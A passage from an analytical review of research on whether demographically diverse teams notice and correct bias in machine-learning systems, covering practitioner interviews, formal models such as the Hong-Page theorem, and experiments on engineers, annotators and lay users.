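The claim about team composition covers correcting bias as well as noticing it, so what happens after someone speaks up also matters. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, held in late 2019, about work on the social effects of AI, including fairness. Several said their own seniority was the reason colleagues listened to their concerns. A less senior data scientist had seen ethical problems but found it hard to get managers and the responsible-AI team to communicate, and said that "more senior people are making the decisions."

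Practitioners with less authority had to persuade people in other ways. One interviewee took screenshots of a system's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, found out. These tactics worked because organisations mostly acted under outside pressure, especially from the press. The tactics may work less well for a bias that affects a small group and is unlikely to make the news.

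Interviewees also had to justify their work with measures that did not suit it, such as revenue, clicks and the number of new users. A correction that helps a group as small as the deaf applicants in the hiring example will barely change these measures. A deaf colleague might notice the problem at once but have no figures to persuade a product manager to delay the release.

In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to launch. Most interviewees hoped such reviews would one day be compulsory before companies released new features. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups went further and proposed giving individual employees, internal committees, outside investors and board members some power to veto a system. Nobody could overrule a veto for other reasons.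 The participants were a self-selected group who cared about the subject and were discussing an imaginary company, so the proposal is not evidence that a veto works.

Olson and colleagues cite two 2023 studies with similar findings. According to their summary, David Gray Widder and others found that people who raise ethical concerns often have to rely on personal initiative to overcome organisational barriers, and Ali and others found that prioritising product launches hindered people who worked on AI ethics. Fairness specialists at the companies Yan and colleagues studied were in a similar position, since their advice was optional.

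Olson and colleagues' own survey is more encouraging. Of the 123 respondents who reported ethical issues in their employer's software, 61 per cent felt that colleagues valued their opinions on the subject. A quarter could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem. Of those who answered a question about sharing their views with senior colleagues, 27 per cent said that doing so rarely or never influenced the final product.

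Deadlines reduced that influence. Only 22 respondents said their employer's top priority for new features was meeting the release date, but 14 of them said this interfered with attention to ethical issues.

Women in this survey were more likely than men to feel that colleagues valued their opinions, and Black respondents were more likely to feel this than white respondents. Black and South Asian respondents were also more likely than white respondents to say that their views had changed the product. If these findings held generally, they would remove one objection to the claim that team composition makes a difference, which is that companies recruit people from under-represented groups and then ignore them.

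But the survey can't distinguish the effects of sex and race from those of country, because it mainly recruited 62 white men from the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and 61 Black women from the Global South. The women may have worked for employers that listened more to everyone. Women and Black respondents were also more likely to say that their employers had discussed ethics with new staff, which fits this explanation. By contrast, Sultana and colleagues cite a finding that 82 per cent of women in information technology feel unheard.

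### The burden on the person who notices

Raising concerns can also harm the people who raise them. Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did responsible-AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs. These volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers. A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, about a year after the interviews, though Rakova and colleagues don't say why.

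Some people are less able to take that risk than others. Olson and colleagues cite research, including the study by Widder and others, that links financial insecurity to less involvement with ethical concerns. An engineer whose visa or rent depends on the job may notice a bias and keep quiet. A company that hires such a person for their perspective will learn little from it unless speaking up is safe.

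Sultana and colleagues surveyed 253 software engineers about bias at work. They described short fictional incidents and asked whether respondents had experienced anything similar. Women were more than three times as likely as men to have missed out on career development, been given tasks based on stereotypes or worked in an unwelcoming environment. People from marginalised ethnic backgrounds were disproportionately targeted by attacks on their identity. Because the researchers recruited partly through mailing lists for minority developers, the survey may overstate how common these experiences are.

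If managers already give women less prominent tasks, women will have fewer chances to influence the choice of data or the release date. Unpaid work on bias could make this worse by taking time from the tasks that lead to promotion. This is an inference from two separate studies, since Rakova and colleagues report their interviewees' jobs, education and countries but not their sex or ethnicity. Neither study measured how often colleagues expect a minority employee to speak for a whole group.

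That expectation is nevertheless implicit in the Brazilian interviews. One participant said that a team with no LGBT, Black or Indigenous members will miss important perspectives, which implies that each member brings the perspective of a group. The 25 participants included one Black person and two people with disabilities. One person can't represent a whole group, because the members of any group differ. For example, a deaf engineer who grew up signing may know little about the needs of someone who lost their hearing at 60.

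The interviewee who said that deaf colleagues had saved the team effort and money was describing a benefit to the company, which would otherwise have had to buy the knowledge they supplied. The published remarks describe what these colleagues did for the team, but not whether the company treated it as part of their jobs, gave them time for it or paid them for it.

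## Models of how a mixed team could find or cancel more errors

Formal models treat finding errors and cancelling them as separate mechanisms, because they have different implications for who should be on a team and how it should make decisions. A deaf colleague can improve a product by noticing that it won't work for deaf users. Two annotators can improve a dataset by making opposite mistakes that cancel out, even if neither notices them.

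### Noticing a flaw

Suppose each of *n* reviewers has a probability *p* of noticing a particular flaw in a dataset, and that they notice flaws independently of one another. The team misses the flaw only if every reviewer misses it, so the probability that somebody notices it is:

P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of one another, at least one of them will notice it 83 per cent of the time. If all five always notice the same flaws, the team's chance is still 30 per cent.

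Some flaws are much easier for some people to notice than for others. Suppose a hearing reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that a model for scoring video interviews fails deaf applicants, and a deaf reviewer has a 60 per cent chance. A team of five hearing reviewers would notice the flaw 23 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with a deaf reviewer would raise that to 67 per cent.

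A team of independent reviewers is also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to a sound dataset 10 per cent of the time, the team will raise at least one false alarm 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if they all make the same mistakes.

The way a team decides can reverse the advantage of having independent reviewers. If a team acts only when at least three of its five reviewers have noticed the flaw, the team of independent reviewers acts 16 per cent of the time and the team of identical ones 30 per cent. Dataset builders who settle annotators' disagreements by majority vote run the same risk.

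### Averaging out errors

A team can also combine numerical predictions, such as two people's ratings of an applicant, by averaging them. How much this helps depends on the error correlation, *r*, which measures how far two people, or the models they build, make the same mistakes on the same cases. If each predictor's errors have variance *s*², the variance of their average is:

(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

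With *s*² = 100, reducing the error correlation *r* from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the variance of the average of two predictors from 80 to 60. Averaging more predictors reduces the variance further, but never below *rs*², which is 60 when the correlation is 0.6.

Averaging does not remove a bias that the predictors share. If both rate women 10 points too low, so does their average. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so this bias contributes 100. The same reduction in error correlation would cut the squared error for women from 180 to 160, but adding more predictors with the same bias could not bring it below 100. If only one of the two predictors has this bias, the average is 5 points too low. Two models that learn from the same hiring record are likely to share its label bias, even if a man built one and a woman built the other.

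More disagreement doesn't guarantee a better average either. If the right answer is 30, guesses of 20 and 20 average 20, which is 10 too low. Guesses of 20 and 60 average 40, which is 10 too high. The second pair is much further apart, but its average is no better because the guess of 60 is much less accurate than the 20 it replaced.

### Diverse searchers against the best searchers

The best-known formal argument for diverse teams is about group problem solving. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 chosen at random. They give conditions under which the random group does better.

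In their simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a high value. Each searcher is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A searcher with the steps 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries four points ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps reaches a higher value. The next searcher starts from that point, and the group stops when no searcher can find a higher value.

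| Group size and longest step allowed | Best individual searchers | Random searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 searchers, 12 points | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 searchers, 12 points | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 searchers, 20 points | 93.52 | 96.08 |

*Average value the group reached, over 50 trials.*

The best searchers tend to use the same few steps, so they get stuck in the same places. A randomly chosen group has more steps to try.

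Hong and Page also prove a theorem about a population with a limited number of searcher types. They assume that no searcher moves to a worse solution, that none always finds the best one, that at least one type will move on from any given solution except the best, and that one type is better on average than the others. A group gets stuck only where all its members do. Under these assumptions, there are group sizes for which a random group beats a group of the best performers from a larger random pool.

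In the proof, a large enough random group will almost certainly include every type and therefore reach the best solution. If the pool of candidates is much larger than the group, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type. A group of copies gets stuck wherever one copy would, so it sometimes fails to reach the best solution.

Page, in *Making the Difference*, uses similar reasoning to argue that corporate spending on diversity makes good business sense. Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem can't be applied this way. Her example uses six types of searcher, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will very probably produce all six types, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will very probably be fifty copies of the best type. The mixed group unsurprisingly wins, but an employer with only six applicants can't hire fifty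 copies of the best one.

Thompson, a mathematician, also found an error in the theorem. It can fail if two solutions are equally good, because a searcher can then move from one to the other without improving anything. The error can be fixed by assuming that no two solutions have the same value. She added that the simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions, because all the searchers can get stuck at the same point. She argued that the random groups won because they were random. Groups she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group.

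Grim, Singer and colleagues answered this last point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Hong and Page's measure treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead chose groups whose lists covered as many different steps as possible, and these groups clearly beat random ones. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) also defends diversity as the explanation. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but values her discussion of randomisation.

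These replies support the simulation better than they support using the theorem to guide hiring. Grim and colleagues reproduced the original result, with random groups winning in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs, but it depended on the kind of problem. On a ring of random values, a searcher who does well on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" searchers are just the luckiest. They then made the values change more gradually by setting only some points at random and drawing straight lines between them. Success now carried over between problems, as real expertise does. Once the random points were more than four apart on average, the best searchers narrowly won. Random groups regained the lead when searchers could use a wider range of steps, and they usually did better when everyone searched at once instead of taking turns.

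Other critics go further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives a theorem that ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

The models also leave out the main difficulty with biased labels. Huang (2023) points out in *Landscapes and Bandits* that the searchers in these models are never mistaken about the value of a solution. A team working from the biased hiring record is mistaken about it, because a model that copies the managers' bias scores well on that record. Unless someone first questions that score, a more diverse group of searchers may only get better at finding a model that reproduces the bias.

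### Kinds of difference and how they could help

In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) distinguish three meanings of "diverse". A group is diverse in the egalitarian sense if it has equal numbers from each category, and in the representative sense if its makeup matches that of a chosen population. In the normic sense, it is diverse if it departs from the dominant group, for example by giving extra places to people whom institutions have excluded.

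Suppose one ethnic group makes up 40 per cent of a population and holds most of the power, and three others make up 20 per cent each. A team with equal numbers from all four groups is the most diverse in the egalitarian sense, but it under-represents the largest group. Suppose also that team A has six members from the dominant group, two from each of two smaller groups and none from the fourth, while team B has none from the dominant group, two from each of the same two groups and six from the fourth. The two teams are equally diverse in the egalitarian sense, but team B is more diverse in the normic sense.

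The meaning that suits a team depends on its job. A company labeling hate speech in several Spanish dialects might want annotators in proportion to the speakers of each dialect. If most people overlook certain insults, it might want more annotators from the groups those insults target.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also describe two routes by which diversity could improve a team's work. The cognitive route relies on members knowing different things or approaching a task differently. It can work even if they never meet, as when a company averages annotators' separate ratings. The second route, information elaboration, concerns how people share and examine what they know. People in a homogeneous group often assume that their colleagues already know what they know, so they don't mention it. They also trust one another too readily and hesitate to disagree. Visible differences can lead people to expect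 other views and therefore to explain and check more, even if they all know the same things.

A tightly specified task leaves little room for the first route, and an experiment in which programmers work alone can't test the second. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga therefore expect composition to matter more when a team is deciding what to predict than when engineers are fitting a model to a fixed target. In the hiring example, composition would matter most when the team chose "hired" as the outcome to predict.

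### From demographic difference to different mistakes

The cognitive route supports hiring across demographic groups only if people from those groups tend to notice different things. None of the models above can establish this. Hong and Page say their result concerns only functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent and solve problems. They find it plausible that race, gender or age influences those differences, but they start by assuming that the differences exist.

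The benefit of a mixed team depends on how much less correlated its members' errors are. Suppose two engineers of the same sex have an error correlation of 0.6, and a man and a woman with the same training have one of 0.55. Replacing one of two men with a woman would cut the variance of their average from 80 to 77.5. If an engineer and a recruiter had a correlation of 0.2, pairing them would cut it to 60. These numbers are invented, and the real correlations have to be measured, as at least one experiment has done for programmers.

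The link may also differ from one bias to another. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss standpoint theory, a school of philosophy holding that members of marginalised groups can, in some contexts, understand an institution better than those it benefits. Its proponents treat this as an empirical question. They add that belonging to such a group makes this understanding more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because it also takes active engagement with the issues. For example, a woman who has never thought about how managers choose staff may miss the bias in the hiring record.

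### Friction, conformity and silence

In some models, demographic diversity helps a group even when everybody reasons identically. Fazelpour and Steel, in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, simulate a group trying to find the better of two options. Huang compares the task to choosing between two coins that land heads 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. Each member keeps tossing whichever coin seems better so far and sees other members' results. After a run of bad luck, the whole group may abandon the better coin, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

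Conformity can make this worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O’Connor, 2023) models people who, other things being equal, prefer to do what their neighbours do. Someone who suspects the neglected coin is better may still toss the popular one, and so learn nothing about the neglected one.

Fazelpour and Steel divide their simulated group into two social groups. Members of each trust the other group's results less, or feel less pressure to copy its members. In some circumstances, this improves the whole group's performance. As *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* explains, low trust slows the spread of information and can prevent a group from agreeing too early on something false.

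Huang combined this kind of model with the search for high values on a ring. Demographic diversity helped less as the members' search methods became more varied. If real teams behave like this, a group of engineers with the same training would gain more from demographic diversity than a group that already mixes professions. In a simulation by Ophelia Deroy and others, different learning strategies alone did not produce the benefit credited to them, which may instead come from a moderate unwillingness to conform.

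The friction that keeps a simulated group from agreeing too early could also keep a real team from believing a correct warning. Hong and Page caution that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that diverse groups may take longer to agree, or may never agree. The builders of recommender systems who had about two hours a week for bias did not have time for many long arguments. Fazelpour and Rubin (2024), in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, note that findings from cognitive science mostly cover small groups over short periods, so they provide little evidence about whether such friction decreases or increases over years.

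A team can lose most of the gain from a colleague who notices more if that colleague often stays silent. In the team with one deaf reviewer, suppose that the four hearing reviewers always speak up when they notice the flaw, but the deaf reviewer does so only a quarter of the time because they are outnumbered. The chance that the team learns of the flaw falls from 67 to 31 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for an all-hearing team. If two of the five reviewers were deaf and each felt able to speak half the time, the chance would be 58 per cent.

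Those rates of speaking up are assumptions, but they fit the conditions under which Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect diversity to help: the group is already less homogeneous, members share power more equally, and leaders support colleagues from marginalised groups. They warn that without such conditions, adding one person from an under-represented group and expecting better results may set that person up to fail.

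## Experiments on whether composition changes the result

Researchers can test whether men and women who build models make different mistakes by giving them the same task. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of facts that appear in a job application. Each engineer built a model alone and applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers then compared the 8.2 million predictions with the real scores.

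About 80 per cent of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. The test scores came from an OECD survey of adult skills. Unlike the outcomes in the hiring record, they don't depend on a manager's opinion. The experiment therefore covers sample selection bias but not label bias. In the data experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, label bias did more damage than missing rows.

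The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

| Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The same reminder and a short guide to correcting sample selection bias |

In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the biased sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Suppose, for example, that men and women both average 50 points, but the women in the sample average only 40. A model trained on the sample may mark every woman down by about 10 points. To measure this directly, the researchers also had the models score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

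The engineers had a reason to correct the bias, because their results depended on accuracy for a representative group of people. Under the plan, students had to reach a pass mark and could earn extra credit, and the researchers varied both at random. Freelancers were to compete for prizes and bonuses. Most practitioners in the interview studies had no such reward.

### Better data did more than a warning

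Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and a third of that benefit came from their extra effort. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an additional hour of work is worth more when the data is good. If the same holds in companies, a team with biased data may also put less work into its model.

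The reminder and the guide help to separate noticing bias from correcting it. The reminder alerted the engineers to possible bias and made their models more accurate, but mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. A colleague who merely says that the data could be biased may therefore do little to correct the bias. A more specific warning, such as that the women in the sample are unusual, might help more, but the experiment didn't test one.

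The guide avoided jargon and drew on research about weighting examples and creating artificial ones. Engineers who understood it reduced the bias in their models, but most did not understand it and ended up with worse models than engineers who received only the reminder. Those who understood the guide may already have been better programmers, so their success doesn't prove that teaching it to everyone would work.

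### Equally biased, but wrong in different places

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed little bias on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test times how quickly people link men and women with words about careers and family.

This is the most direct test so far of whether a programmer's background affects the bias in a finished model. It measures the combined result of noticing a problem, deciding to correct it and correcting it, so a woman who noticed the problem but could not correct it would count the same as a man who noticed nothing. The result still weakens the claim that team composition makes a difference, because the data was biased against women and the women had ample opportunity to draw on their own experience.

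The evidence is much weaker for race. Of the 400 engineers, 71 per cent were men. By race, 52 per cent were East Asian, 28 per cent white, 15 per cent Indian and only about 5 per cent Black or Latino. With just 20 Black or Latino engineers, about five in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed even a large difference between them and the other engineers.

The four-page published summary gives no effect sizes or margins of error, so there could also be a moderate difference between men and women despite the finding of "no evidence". Its head counts are also inconsistent. If the 60 freelancers were 20 per cent of the engineers, there were 300 engineers in total, but 8.2 million predictions, with each engineer predicting for 20,000 people, implies 410. The number of women could therefore have been anywhere from about 87 to 119. The registered plan was for 464 engineers in total.

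The engineers' mistakes differed by sex, although the amount of bias did not. Two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore cancelled more errors than averaging two men's, and gave better predictions, consistent with the formula for averaging errors.

Cowgill and colleagues describe the information that the other sex adds as "uncorrelated", but this can hardly be literally true of the total errors. Almost any model, whoever built it, will underestimate someone who left school at 15 but is brilliant at mathematics, so the models' errors about that person will be in the same direction. The size of the gain depends on how much correlation remained, which the summary doesn't report.

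The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. Men and women may have approached the problem differently. But most of the engineers were taking a course together, and if male students mostly discussed the homework with other men, that alone could have made their models similar. The researchers adapted the experiment to limit cheating and the spread of information between groups, which makes the second explanation less likely. The public part of their plan includes a comparison of programmers by demographic background but does not mention correlated errors, so that finding needs a second experiment more than the others do.

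### Teams that never met

The "teams" in this result were pairs of models. The researchers averaged the predictions of two engineers' separate models. Nobody discussed the data, persuaded a colleague or withheld an opinion, so the experiment leaves out both the benefits and the friction that theoretical models of group discussion describe.

It also means that a company would not get this benefit simply by hiring women. A mixed team that builds one model together has nothing to average, so the company would have to ask men and women to build separate models and then combine them, which costs more than building one. It might get as much benefit from two engineers of the same sex who use different methods, but the summary doesn't report that comparison.

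Averaging models' predictions can improve them without making them less biased, because averaging keeps any bias that all the models share. Cowgill and colleagues report that averaging across sexes improved performance, but they do not report that it reduced the gap between men and women.

Reports of these findings can easily confuse bias with error. The technology news site VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report because it had misinterpreted the findings. The corrected article explains that individual engineers were about equally biased and that men were more likely to repeat one another's errors. It still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", although the researchers found correlated prediction errors.

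### Student pairs and a bank's loan system

In another experiment, people did work together. For *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) paired 54 software students at random. Each pair spent about an hour choosing features for an AI system that would help a fictional bank approve loans.

The features came as 24 user stories, short statements of what a user wants the software to do. Eight promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were unrelated to it. In one story, a customer with little credit history wants the bank to consider other evidence. In another, a loan officer wants to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The pairs gave each story a priority from 1 (very low or do not build) to 4 (high).

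Each pair's fairness score was the number of fairness-promoting stories it rated 4 plus the number of risky stories it rated 1, with a maximum of 16. Magalhães and colleagues compared pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with pairs in which both students identified as heterosexual.

| Average number of stories per pair | 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs | 14 non-diverse pairs |
|---|---|---|
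| Fairness-promoting, rated 4 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky, rated 1 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness score (sum of the two) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fairness-promoting, rated 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Risky, rated 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Errors (fairness-promoting rated 1, or risky rated 4) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The scores differ by less than half a story, although the title says that diversity promotes fairness. The difference amounts to five or six of the 208 ratings that could have counted towards the LGBTQ-diverse pairs' scores. Magalhães and colleagues did not run a statistical test because they considered the sample too small. If the scores of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

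The two kinds of pairs also did better on different halves of the score. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more of the risky features, but the non-diverse pairs gave top priority to more of the features that promote fairness. Adding the two counts treats rejecting a risky feature and prioritizing a helpful one as equally valuable, though someone who is refused a loan may not value them equally.

Magalhães and colleagues interpret the middle ratings in favour of the LGBTQ-diverse pairs. They read 2s and 3s as careful consideration when those pairs gave more of them to fairness-promoting stories, but as hesitation when the non-diverse pairs gave more of them to risky stories. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs may instead have tended to give lower ratings overall. Their ratings of the eight neutral stories could help to test this, but the published comparison leaves those out.

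Even the small difference in errors is doubtful. If every pair rated every story, subtracting the other rows of the table from the total number of ratings leaves 29 errors for the 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 31 for the 14 others. The non-diverse pairs would then average slightly fewer errors, 2.21 compared with 2.23. A discrepancy of one rating in each group is enough to reverse the result.

The researchers defined the groups after the students had finished. They asked about gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and socio-economic background, and chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs almost evenly. Asking afterwards protected the students' privacy, and random pairing prevented friends with similar views from choosing each other. But the two groups may also have differed in sex or race, and random assignment doesn't reliably even out such differences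 with so few pairs.

"LGBTQ-diverse" is also an odd measure of a mixed team, since it includes a pair of gay men. Such a pair might score well because both men recognise discrimination, rather than because they differ. No students did the task alone, so the experiment can't separate what one person brings from what two different people achieve by talking.

The pairs' written explanations fit the composition claim somewhat better. LGBTQ-diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and discrimination, and the other pairs wrote more about profit and the scope of the project. But one LGBTQ-diverse pair said it had looked for ways to raise the bank's profit, and one non-diverse pair cited human rights.

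This experiment mainly measures decision-making. The students had to recognise that a feature was unfair, but they were given a sentence describing it. They had no dataset to examine and nothing to correct.

### Who notices a skewed dataset

Experiments at Penn State and Oregon State universities tested whether lay people notice bias in training data. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar showed 769 participants a prototype system for recognising emotions and some of the faces supposedly used to train it, then asked whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

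In the first of the three experiments, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a model could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. The second dealt with under-representation, so some participants, for example, saw only white faces in both categories. The third compared five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white, all Black, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

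Most participants noticed no bias in any of the experiments. They generally became suspicious only when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. Sundar was surprised that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face".

The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. This is some of the clearest experimental support for the claim that team composition makes a difference, because the participants looked at the same pictures and their race affected whether they noticed the bias.

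However, this advantage appeared mainly when the data portrayed the participants' own group negatively. An all-white dataset would also serve Black users badly, but a team could not count on a Black colleague to notice the problem from the pictures alone. Neither the university's account nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the difference, so we cannot calculate how much a Black colleague would raise a team's chance of noticing bias.

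The experiments also suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on who is on the team. Since people of all backgrounds found bad results easier to recognise than bad data, a team with demographic data could compare the model's errors across groups before release. Practitioners might also do better than lay people at spotting the skewed pictures, since they can count the faces in each category instead of judging by eye.

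A later experiment at Penn State tested another alternative, a tool that coached people to write more inclusive prompts for AI images. The tool made people more aware of bias and more confident about reducing it, but they also found it frustrating, and some resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist".

### Expectations and attitudes

People may overlook a bias because it produces the results they expect. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this idea on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants completed a coding task in which it was easy to make a particular mistake. The experiment randomly varied whether the mistake led to an expected result or a surprising one. Applicants were 20 per cent more likely to detect the mistake when the result was surprising. If 50 in 100 would have detected it when the result was expected, 60 in 100 would have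 done so when the result was surprising.

This could help explain why the engineers who predicted mathematics scores left so much bias in their models. The biased sample matched a stereotype, so low predictions for women might not have looked like a mistake to anyone who believed it. When team members expect different things, someone is more likely to be surprised and check. But Ferman and Finamor varied the result, not the applicants' backgrounds, and women can also believe stereotypes about women.

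Attitudes may be a better predictor than sex of who will notice gender bias. Krieg (2022), in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, describes an experiment by Otterbacher and others in which participants with sexist attitudes seemed less likely to identify and report gender bias in image-search results. The implicit association test did not predict which engineers would write less biased code, but the two findings are compatible because Otterbacher's participants only had to notice the bias, while the engineers also had to remove it.

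Auditors may need less personal experience of bias if they are told where to look for it. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people try to provoke a language model into producing hateful or stereotyped text about particular groups. Members of each group made half of the attempts against it, and they were not significantly more successful than outsiders. The instructions named the group to target, so testers didn't have to think of it themselves. However, when people judged the output, members of the targeted group were more likely to say that it broke the rules.

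### Who considers a bias harmful

After a team notices a bias, someone has to decide whether it matters. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how 2,179 people in the United States made this judgement. Each person saw three sets of image-search results that earlier research had identified as biased, plus pictures of trees or flowers for comparison, and rated how harmful the bias was.

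| Share who rated the results at least somewhat harmful | Professors or doctors, all men | Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | Babies, all white, or chief executives, all white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other participants | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other participants | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
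| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other participants | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

Gender made the most consistent difference. When Kingsley and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics they measured, people of marginalised genders had between 1.56 and 1.89 times the odds of giving a more severe rating. This held even for the pictures of couples, where the bias concerned sexual orientation. A team with more women might therefore be more willing to act on a bias, including one that affects other people.

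Race did not have the same effect. People from marginalised races were no more likely than white participants to see harm in the doctors or the babies, and they were slightly less likely to see it in the couples. This may not contradict the Penn State result, because the experiments differ in important ways. Kingsley and colleagues combined all marginalised races into one category, while the Penn State team compared Black and white participants. The search results also left people out, whereas the pictures that Black participants at Penn State objected to showed their group as unhappy.

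The researchers wanted to learn who is more likely to "detect" bias, but a harm rating doesn't measure detection, because a person can notice that all the doctors are men and consider it harmless. Of 108 written answers from people who saw no harm, 10 argued that the results reflected society and 31 that they were already diverse enough, often because they showed people of several races. One participant noticed that most of the couples were straight but was satisfied because the weddings included people of different races.

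People with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation also gave more severe ratings, as did people who often experienced discrimination. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference. Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting such people as allies, so that members of marginalised groups don't have to examine all the offensive material themselves. They also suggest recruiting people who are aware of bias in society, but their figures give little reason to select the most aware. For all three sets of pictures, people who called themselves "not very aware" gave higher ratings on average than those who called themselves "very aware", after adjusting for the other factors.

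A later survey, *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), also found greater concern among women. In it, 75 per cent of women were concerned about the under-representation of minorities in training data, compared with 38 per cent of men. But people who are concerned about bias do not necessarily detect it. Of all respondents, 89 per cent knew that AI can be biased, but only 41 per cent could confirm having encountered it.

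Other judgements about fairness depend more on politics. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) measured how fair people thought it was for an algorithm to use particular facts about a person. Less liberal respondents gave higher ratings, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for each political step, but ratings did not differ significantly by sex, race, age or education. On a question like whether the bank should flag low-income neighbourhoods, a team mixed by sex and race could still agree too easily if all its members vote the same way.

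Differences in people's judgements can affect a model trained on them, but not always in a predictable direction. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes models trained on fairness judgements from different groups. The models' accuracy differed significantly with the sex, race and age of the people who supplied the judgements. Yet a model trained on one group's judgements was not consistently the best at predicting that group's views. A company that changed who labels its data could expect a different model, but would have to test it to find out whom it suited better.

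## Statistical comparisons of annotators and of working teams

Annotators are easier to compare than software teams because every label in a dataset comes from one person whose background researchers can record. Most comparisons concern labels for offensive text. Online platforms train models on these labels to decide which posts to hide, so the models learn their annotators' idea of what is offensive.

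In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

| Annotator's characteristic | Link with rating the anti-Black posts as offensive | Share of the variation in ratings |
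|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Correlation of −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Correlation of 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | Correlation of −0.37 | 14% |
| Sex | Women higher by 0.32 standard deviations | 2.5% |
| Race | Black annotators higher by 0.30 standard deviations | 1% |

*The last column squares each correlation, after converting the differences for sex and race into correlations.*

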